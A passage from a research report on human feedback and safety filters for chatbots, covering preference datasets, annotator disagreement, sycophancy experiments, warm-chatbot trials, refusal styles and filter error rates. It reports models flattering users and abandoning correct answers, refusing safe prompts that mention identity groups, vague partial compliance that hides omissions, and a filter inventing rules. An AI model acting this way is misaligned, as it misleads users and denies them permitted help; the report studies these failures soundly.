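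Refusals also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the data, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful part. The auditors inserted each of 50 identity terms into 50 test prompts about discrimination. On the safe prompts, the GPT-2 model refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Someone asking an innocent question about their own community could therefore get a refusal because crowdworkers had used its name while trying to provoke a model.

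When the auditors removed every prompt containing an identity term and retrained the models, the GPT-2 model refused fewer safe prompts (23%) but also fewer unsafe ones (49%). A second model's refusals of safe prompts barely changed. The association between identity terms and harm is therefore only part of the explanation.

The audit has limits. The auditors labelled the replies themselves, with one person per reply, and they counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so an apology for confusion could be counted as a refusal on principle. Their models are tiny by current standards, and a large model that was also given better data might not behave this way. But the hand-labelled figures describe the data itself, so they don't depend on which model is trained on it. They also make it harder to accept that making a model safer must always make it less useful. Half of the 100 influential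 papers that the auditors surveyed mention this trade-off, often as a consequence of safety, but some of the lost usefulness may come from poor data.

### Widening the pool

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to find out what happens when a wider range of people give the feedback. Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the personalisation proposal described earlier, and her colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They recruited 300 people each from the UK and the US, matching the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world they ran 33 separate national studies, so that the more active workforces in Europe and North America would not dominate the sample.

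Participants first filled in a survey about themselves, including a short "constitution" in their own words for how an AI should behave. Each then held six conversations. Two could be about anything, two concerned the participant's values, and two concerned something that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. Unlike plain comparisons, the sliders give some sense of how strongly people preferred one reply to another, though two people who like a reply equally may rate it differently.

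The survey showed disagreement among participants before they had talked to a model. They broadly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, giving these average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Their ratings of whether an AI should reflect their own values averaged 54 and were spread across the whole scale.

Their preferences between models also varied by region and topic. Relative to the overall ranking, one small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. A model called Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and poorly in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of this variation is noise. Kirk and colleagues found that the order of the top ten models became unclear when they sampled 100 people at random, which is a reason for caution about relying on 40 or 115 annotators.

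The team then simulated letting groups drawn from the British and American samples choose their favourite model, and measured how well each choice suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose badly, and all-male groups tended to pick models that other people liked less. In the American data, groups of 100 white people chose better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. No single model pleased most people. The one that Americans chose most often won only 45% of the time when it appeared among the four.

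PRISM's participants are more diverse than those of earlier datasets, but they do not represent the world's population. All of them speak English, and they are disproportionately white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer multi-country dataset, describes PRISM as leaning heavily towards the West and too small to train models for particular countries. Researchers still use PRISM because few other datasets link ratings to detailed profiles of the raters, which is the reason *PRISM-X* (2026) gives for reusing it to study personalised training.

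Zhang and colleagues found a deeper problem in the replies that people get to judge. They commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked a favourite from four replies to each. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared the replies to differ along one of two scales that political scientists use to compare values across the world. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on security and survival to one on individual self-expression.

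People in all five countries clustered around the balanced middle, with a substantial share in every corner. By contrast, nearly all the English answers from the 21 language models tested on the same prompts fell in the secular, self-expressive region, which contained only 41% of people's preferences. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers. The 41% is approximate because another language model classified the answers, with 80% to 91% accuracy.

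Annotators can only choose from the replies a model offers them. Suppose someone writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, religious annotators will pick the least bad, and the data will not show what they wanted. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four replies sampled in the usual way contained at least one with traditional values.

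The researchers raised the share of sets containing a traditional reply to 60% simply by asking one model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values". They then tested whether this helped training. Using PRISM's prompts, they had a language model act as an annotator who always favoured one kind of reply, such as traditional ones, and tried to train chatbots to match. Fine-tuning on ordinary candidate replies changed the chatbots little, even when the replies came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied replies, the trained chatbot beat the original roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The same kind of model judged both the training and the results, so the test shows what a chatbot can learn from the data but not whether real users would be happier. Still, it suggests that recruiting more diverse annotators achieves little if they all choose from the same narrow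 range of replies.

Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, with annotators from the same five countries. Most of them judged many more replies than PRISM's participants did, and for 44% of comparisons they also explained their choice in writing. The researchers compare it with its predecessors as follows:

| | Helpful and Harmless | PRISM | Community Alignment |
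|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave judgements | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Countries with balanced samples | None | UK, US | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The dataset in the last row is the most useful for the question of representation. Because ten people judged the same replies, a developer can see where they disagree and decide what to do about it, instead of letting the reward model resolve the disagreement unnoticed. Meta built the dataset and anyone can download it, but no provider, including Meta, is obliged to train its products on it. Its five countries also leave out most of the world, including all of Africa and East Asia.

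### When the judges are experts

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained professionals agree on matters within their profession, as one might expect. The study used three certified psychiatrists and a subject where mistakes can be fatal.

They wrote 90 messages that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, covering risks such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis, addiction and eating disorders. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the problem. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each one, giving 360 answers. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together learning a detailed scoring guide and practising with it. Each then worked alone, scoring every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors without knowing which model had written it.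 Two factors concerned potential harm, and the others included correctness, empathy and whether the answer made clear what an AI can't do. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist about their reasoning.

The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on every factor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters or error. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The eight factors ranged from 0.087, for boundaries and disclaimers, to 0.295, for active listening. The figure across all of them was 0.269, so almost three-quarters of the variation came from the raters or error. Averaging the three sets of scores raised the overall reliability to 0.525, which counts only as fair.

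The scores differed in a consistent direction, with psychiatrist A averaging 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64. On boundaries, C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that A gave a 4 on this factor, C gave 163 a 2.

In interviews, the three raters gave reasons for their scores. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and regarded a cold but safe answer as a failure. C stressed that users' cultures and circumstances vary, and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. All three positions are defensible, and more practice with the scoring guide would not have made the raters agree.

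Averaging the scores hides this disagreement. If A gives an answer 4 and C gives it 2, the mean is 3, which the scoring guide assigns to an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist judged the answer that way. A model trained on the average would learn a standard that no one on the panel holds and no one chose. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which mistakes the system makes and which patients they affect.

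RLHF usually relies on comparisons, which remove the effect of consistent differences in strictness, because a judge who always scores one point lower still prefers the same reply. But if C objects to nearly every reply for the same reason, C has no preference between them on that point, so A's preferences decide the ranking and C's objection doesn't appear in the data.

The evidence is weaker in places than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They say that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in their own table it was slightly greater on answers that might reinforce hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points, against 0.598 for suicidal thoughts). The least contentious topic, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, averaged 0.461, so the gap is modest. They also misread one of their scales, treating C's very high scores on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw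 the most danger, when under their scoring guide such scores mean that C saw almost none. C was in fact the strictest judge of disclaimers and the most relaxed about harm, which is harder to explain by a single clinical philosophy. The intraclass correlation also tends to be low when the answers resemble each other, as those of four leading chatbots may well do.

The study used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the US, and each scored every answer once, so it couldn't measure how consistent each was with themselves. The researchers present the result as proof that such disagreement exists and make no claim about how common it is. That is enough to justify their advice that developers report how well their annotators agreed, ask experts to state their approach before they start, and treat sharp disagreement as a reason for human review. The major publications on RLHF rarely report figures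 on annotator agreement.

### Public input into the rules

The people described so far all judged replies. Some projects have instead asked the public what the rules should be, which is closer to the participation that human-centred design calls for.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals using Polis, an online platform that groups voters by how they vote. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The organisers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those that drew broad agreement across the groups, and reworded them as principles that a model could apply when comparing two replies. This excluded statements that split the groups, including one that would have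 had the AI prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two performed about equally on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. The experiment didn't use the public's constitution to govern a product, but Anthropic later added a principle from it, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for its commercial Claude models.

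OpenAI ran its own exercise, called collective alignment, in 2025. It surveyed a little over 1,000 people from different countries about how a model should respond to contentious requests, and compared their preferences with the Model Spec, its published behaviour specification. It reported that people largely agreed with the document. Staff turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, adopted some and declined others.

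In both cases the company chose the participants, the questions and the method for turning answers into rules, and then decided what to adopt. The participants' views were not binding. Kirk and colleagues point out that people who deliberate in a group may reach different conclusions from people asked one at a time, and neither exercise had participants deliberate face to face. Even so, the public can see whether the company adopted a proposed rule.

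### Pay and exposure

The work can harm the people who supply the judgements. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, had labelled text for OpenAI for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. They read passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such material. Workers told the magazine that the job had left them mentally scarred. In May 2024, 97 Kenyan data workers and content moderators published an open letter to US President Joe Biden likening their conditions to modern slavery.

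Research projects that publish their rates pay much more. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. PRISM paid £9 an hour, which was below the UK's minimum wage for most adult employees at the time, though its participants were not employees and the task took about 70 minutes. These rates are examples of what decent pay for this work can look like, but they aren't evidence of what contractors for commercial providers earn.

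People who judge model replies are also exposed to harmful text, like those who label text for filters. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to provoke harmful replies and then choose between them, and in nearly half of the cases the auditors read, the less harmful reply was still harmful. Crowdworkers marked 55% of the question-and-answer pairs in *BeaverTails* as unsafe. Ziems and colleagues compare such work to moderating social media, and describe the people who do it as systematically undervalued and underprotected.

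Using models for more of the labelling, as Ji and colleagues did in part, would spare people some of this reading, but someone would still have to read the worst examples to check the model's labels.

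## Experiments with people: whether the answers people prefer serve them

However well a company chooses and pays its annotators, their comparisons record only a first reaction. The test of benefit depends on how far the answers people choose in a comparison differ from the answers that help them.

Researchers can't reliably measure the gap between the answers people prefer and the answers that serve them by observing ordinary users. If people who use a warm, agreeable chatbot are lonelier than people who use a brusque one, the warm chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have picked it. If researchers assign the chatbots at random, the two groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so any later difference too large to be chance comes from the chatbot. But the experiment only tests the comparison that the researchers set up. The same warm chatbot might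 look harmful compared with a good therapist and helpful compared with a rude stranger.

### What raters reward

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of how human feedback can reward it. The team, mostly Anthropic staff, first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. They often backed down when the user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

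The researchers then looked for the cause in the feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpful part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's own beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a crowdworker preferred a reply. Using only these features, it predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies. Reinforcement learning can still amplify a slight preference for agreement until the model agrees with users much more often.

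A further experiment tested whether reward models and people prefer flattery to the truth. The team collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and prepared three replies to a user who held each one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access also judged each pairing of an explained correction with an agreeing reply. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

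The 95% is less damning than it seems, because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 drafts and compared this polished reply with a curt one. The crowdworkers' errors are more troubling. Flattery can't explain them, because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. They couldn't tell a well-argued falsehood from the truth. Access to reference works might help with that, but more raters working under the same conditions might not.

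Human feedback only partly explains sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and that reinforcement learning increased some forms of it but not others.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta, challenges the simple version of this account. They point out that agreement is often deserved because the user is right. They had a model grade 41,783 exchanges from three preference datasets, recording how far each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. In the Helpful and Harmless data, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models' replies, and 1.5 points in Meta's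 Community Alignment dataset. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where users were right.

When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned against it by 2.3 points. Arena voters also favoured agreement more strongly when the stakes were high. So the amount of flattery in feedback depends heavily on who gives it and what the collectors ask them to do. Meta has an interest in this result because it built the dataset that comes out best, and the two research teams share members.

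Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for other sources of pressure towards undeserved agreement, and their results bear on AI feedback. They had a model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into scoring rules, then trained a small chatbot on the scores. Rules that emphasised a value produced about three points more undeserved agreement than rules that played it down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect. Among values chosen at random, some increased undeserved agreement and others reduced it.

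Personalisation had the larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised undeserved agreement by about seven points. The users were synthetic and the questions were written to elicit such agreement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in real conversations. But it suggests that a provider could collect excellent feedback and then lose some of the benefit by adding a memory feature.

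Providers have tried to reduce sycophancy since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it flattered them. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, though these are the company's own figures.

### Advice that takes the user's side

None of this shows that flattery harms anyone. The best evidence on whether it does is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers two of the three experiments and gives more detail on the method.

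They first measured how often 11 models, tested between March and August 2025, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51%. The models also endorsed 47% of a third set of statements, which described harmful or dishonest acts such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work.

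For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the researchers calculated these rates using only replies that explicitly took a side. This left out most replies, though they report the same pattern when they counted differently. On the Reddit posts, the models had to give a one-word verdict, so the 51% error rate, though poor for a two-way choice, doesn't show what a model would write in a full conversation.

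The experiments were larger and better controlled than most in this field, and the team registered its plans in advance. All 2,405 participants were in the United States and spoke fluent English. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, over issues such as household duties or extended family. In each dispute, the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not, but participants did not know the forum's verdict. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the first experiment, half the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. In the second, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply.

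The third experiment used participants' own disputes. The researchers recruited 1,713 people, turned away 881 who couldn't recall a dispute close enough to one of four types, such as excluding someone, and dropped 32 who failed an attention check. The remaining 800 each discussed their dispute with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse. Participants then rated the model, how right they had been, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale.

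| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, author varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

By those figures, people in the live chat who talked to the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair things than those who talked to the disapproving model. Participants with imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

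Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply affected how people judged themselves. Participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. They were also equally likely to describe the flattering model and the disapproving one as objective. These findings undermine the argument that users know to discount a chatbot's praise.

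The main weakness of the design is that it had no neutral model for comparison, because in trials participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference between the models came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately sought ambiguous disputes and didn't establish who was at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the disapproving model would have served them badly. The researchers also didn't check whether participants later apologised.

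The ratings are solid evidence for a narrower claim, that training a model on such ratings will push it towards taking users' side regardless of the facts, because people gave higher marks to a model that did so. But in the live chat, the flattering model scored only about half a point higher for quality than one that condemned the user. A model that disagreed tactfully, and only when it had reason to, might score almost as well as the flattering one.

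### Liking a chatbot and missing it

A single conversation can't show whether a preference lasts. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM project, ran a longer trial with colleagues from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure.

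The team studied assistants that try to form a relationship with the user by joking, showing emotion, claiming life experience and expressing interest in the person. To control this behaviour precisely, they added a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding the vector to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. The five versions ranged from the vector subtracted at full strength to the vector added at full strength, with the unaltered model in the middle.

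They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, representative of the census, to one of the versions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and answered questions a month later, but the team did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker.

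In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and grew fonder of the cold ones. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout. Companies usually collect feedback after one conversation, when warmth appeals most. A provider that trained on those ratings would overestimate how much regular users enjoy warmth.

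People who used the warm models, by contrast, became more attached, reporting more sadness when conversations ended. The difference averaged about 6 points over the month and grew. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Users of the warm models were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by nearly 6 points. But participants' feeling that the model understood them declined, and it declined faster with the warm models.

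Four weeks of conversations with the models did not measurably improve people's wellbeing. On standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing, the researchers found no discernible difference between people who used warm models and those who used cold ones. People who discussed personal matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). Warm models improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over time.

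Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and their wanting rose or fell. Both rose for 45% and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without missing it more, and 23% missed it more while liking it less. The researchers treat the last pattern as a sign of dependency. The 23% is not an estimate of how many people became dependent, because ratings fluctuate and some people would show the pattern by chance whatever model they used. Comparing groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

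Liking and attachment both peaked when warmth was at half strength, and the warmest version put people off. The team also had another model score 100 commercial and open models for the same behaviour. The median model from 2025 scored about 0.28 on the team's scale, and scores had been rising by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. Typical chatbots were therefore approaching the level that had the strongest effects in the trial.

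### How people take a refusal

Providers also have to decide how a chatbot should turn people down. However often a chatbot declines harmless requests, the wording affects how the person feels about it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 people eight exchanges each, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings. For every request, the participant read a motive to adopt. Someone asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a gift book, or a person looking for jokes to twist into insults. The reply came in one of five styles:

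- a direct refusal with no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declines and offers something related
- partial compliance, which gives general information, leaves out anything specific enough to act on and never mentions that it has done so
- full compliance.

Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Of the alternatives, they accepted partial compliance most readily. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirection fell in between, with explanations doing slightly better, especially on openness. Whether the reply matched what the participant expected mattered most, and the motive on its own made almost no difference.

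Motive did matter in combination with style. People playing someone malicious reacted worse to a justified refusal than people with an innocent motive did to a mistaken one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that working out what users intend is still valuable, which is hard to reconcile with their broader advice to concentrate on the wording of refusals instead.

The researchers also checked whether developers' methods reward partial compliance. Nine language models seldom used it, and several of the six systems they tested for scoring replies ranked it last. They regard this as a failure to match users' preferences. But there is good reason to be wary of fixing it, because partial compliance is defined as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague. The mother who asks about paracetamol would get some general facts about the medicine and no sign that the model had held back the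 part she needed. A blunt refusal would annoy her more, but she would know to ring someone else. Participants in the study had no sick child and never had to act on the reply, so they had little chance to discover what was missing. A provider could keep the general information and state that it has left something out, but the study did not test that version.

The experiment also relied on role play, and the researchers couldn't confirm that people stayed in character. Participants received replies written in advance and couldn't argue with them, whereas real users often rephrase a request or explain why they are asking.

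### When a preference deserves respect

One objection is that adults can decide for themselves what kind of conversation they enjoy. A new parent awake at three in the morning may want a kind word more than a balanced assessment. In Kirk's trial, the warm models were no less helpful, slightly improved people's mood and did no measurable harm to their wellbeing. People don't expect a novel or a football match to lower their score on a depression questionnaire. The largest group of participants came to like the chatbot more and miss it more, as people do with friends. A provider that decides for users that they should have a colder chatbot is practising what Seberger and colleagues call paternalism, and it fails the test of control.

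This is a strong argument for allowing warmth but a much weaker one for allowing automatic agreement. Cheng's participants thought they were getting a fair outside opinion. A pep talk respects the preference of someone who asked for one, but not of someone who asked whether they treated their sister badly. The sister also has a stake in the answer, and she had no say in how the model was trained. Since a friendly tone made no difference to how Cheng's participants judged themselves, a provider could keep the tone and drop the automatic agreement without overriding what most people want from a pleasant assistant.

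Preferences for warmth are harder to take at face value once the product has helped to form them. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm model increased people's appetite for AI companionship, while a single conversation had no such effect a month later. They suggest letting users choose a personality, as some providers already do, which would give people real control. But users choosing between "friendly" and "professional" on a menu aren't told that the friendly option may leave them sadder to log off. In the trial, warmth also made people 14 points more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool, and more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. Users would need to know about these effects for the choice to mean much.

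The experiments don't settle how large these effects are in ordinary life. Cheng and Zheng recruited paid participants through Prolific, and the British participants talked to their chatbot on a fixed schedule, so the results don't show how much they would have used it by choice. Nearly all the outcomes are participants' own ratings, given soon after the conversation. The longest trial lasted four weeks, while many people have used chatbots for years. To protect participants, Cheng's team chose fairly low-stakes quarrels. The results may therefore understate the danger to people in crisis, whom providers should worry about most and researchers can least easily assign at random to a flattering chatbot.

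## Tests of safety filters: what they catch and what they wrongly block

A safety filter is separate from the chatbot, so a provider can add one or make it stricter without retraining anything. Unlike feedback training, it either allows or blocks a single message or answer, and when it wrongly blocks one, the user bears the consequences.

### How a filter decides

The provider starts with a written policy that defines what the filter should stop, usually in categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. People label example texts against the policy, and engineers train a classifier on the labelled texts. The classifier then scores each new message in every category. Azure AI Content Safety, a filter that Microsoft sells, rates each text as safe, low, medium or high in each category.

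A filter's score has no effect until someone sets a threshold and decides what happens to messages that score above it. Besides blocking, replacing or rerouting a message, the system can let it through and flag it for a person to check. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes software that settles the clear cases and passes those near the threshold to a human moderator. Jigsaw, the Alphabet subsidiary that makes the widely used toxicity filter Perspective API, advises against leaving the whole decision to software.

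A company that buys a filter as a service normally chooses the threshold for flagging content and what happens to flagged content. Its users usually have no say in either, though some products let them adjust a setting.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Many filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard models, have built-in categories that fix what counts as unsafe. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls filters of this type "prebaked". *GuardReasoner* (2025) describes the Llama Guard models as language models fine-tuned on red-teaming data, which means prompts and answers from attempts to provoke harmful output.

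An organisation that installs a ready-made safety filter also adopts its developers' judgement of what is unsafe. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2025, sorts unsafe text into nine categories. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists these categories, which include "Politically Sensitive Topics" as well as violence, self-harm and copyright violation. A Norwegian newspaper that used the filter on its comment pages would have to notice and ignore that category to avoid treating political argument as a hazard.

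The alternative is a model that reads the policy at run time. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, in two sizes that anyone can download. The deployer supplies its own policy and the text to check, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's guide, written with the online-safety group ROOST, recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and short examples close to the borderline. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person.

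This makes a rule much easier to change. OpenAI also publishes ready-made policies for products that teenagers use, and the one on dangerous activities allows advice to contact poison control after taking too much medication. A deployer whose filter kept blocking the mother who asked about paracetamol could add a similar sentence to its policy. With a prebaked filter, someone would have to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

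The flexibility reduces accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models had to judge each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right on all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's much bigger GPT-5 and 52.2% for the company's internal tool, Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on any single policy is higher, because small errors compound across policies. If each text came with ten policies and the errors were independent, 46% would mean about 93% accuracy on each. OpenAI accepts that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks.

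Reading a policy is also slow and takes a lot of computing. OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to decide which messages Safety Reasoner should examine, so a message that the classifiers miss never reaches it. Even so, TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning in some launches. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tried limiting how long such filters reason and training them so that an operator can turn the reasoning off. They also found that filters that reason need far fewer training examples to perform as well as those that don't.

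An auditor can read the filter's reasoning for blocking a message, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that don't appear in the policy.

Filters are harder to compare than their published scores suggest. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes an open-source filter, points out that the labellers of popular test sets such as ToxicChat used inconsistent criteria, so a filter can lose marks for correctly following its own policy. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a dataset it had published in 2022, and had to adapt one of its current policies to fit the old labels.

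### Rare harms and wrong flags

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages and 1,000 of them are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Both figures look good, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong:

| | Wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages | Wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
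| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 48.7% |

The reason is that harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces a large number of mistakes. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (catch rate × harmful messages) / (catch rate × harmful messages + false-flag rate × harmless messages)

For nine in ten flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 9,500.

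A test set can hide this. Researchers often build test sets that are half harmful and half harmless, as Hartmann and colleagues did, because this makes filters easier to compare. On such a set, 99% of the flags from the first filter in the table would be correct, but only because the mix of messages is different.

Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but makes the filter miss more harmful messages. A second check can do better. If a slower filter with the same error rates re-examined only the 10,940 messages flagged by the first, it would keep about 903 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones, so 90% of the final flags would be right. The slower filter would read only about 1% of the traffic, which is the attraction of OpenAI's arrangement. However, either filter can miss a harmful message, and together they would miss nearly 10% of them. The calculation also assumes that the two filters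 make unrelated mistakes. If both learned from data in which the word "gay" mostly appears in abuse, they will tend to flag the same innocent sentences.

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what the system does when the filter flags a message. Showing a poison helpline number to 9,990 people who don't need it is a minor nuisance. Refusing to answer them is worse, and closing their accounts would be indefensible.

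### Where to put the filter

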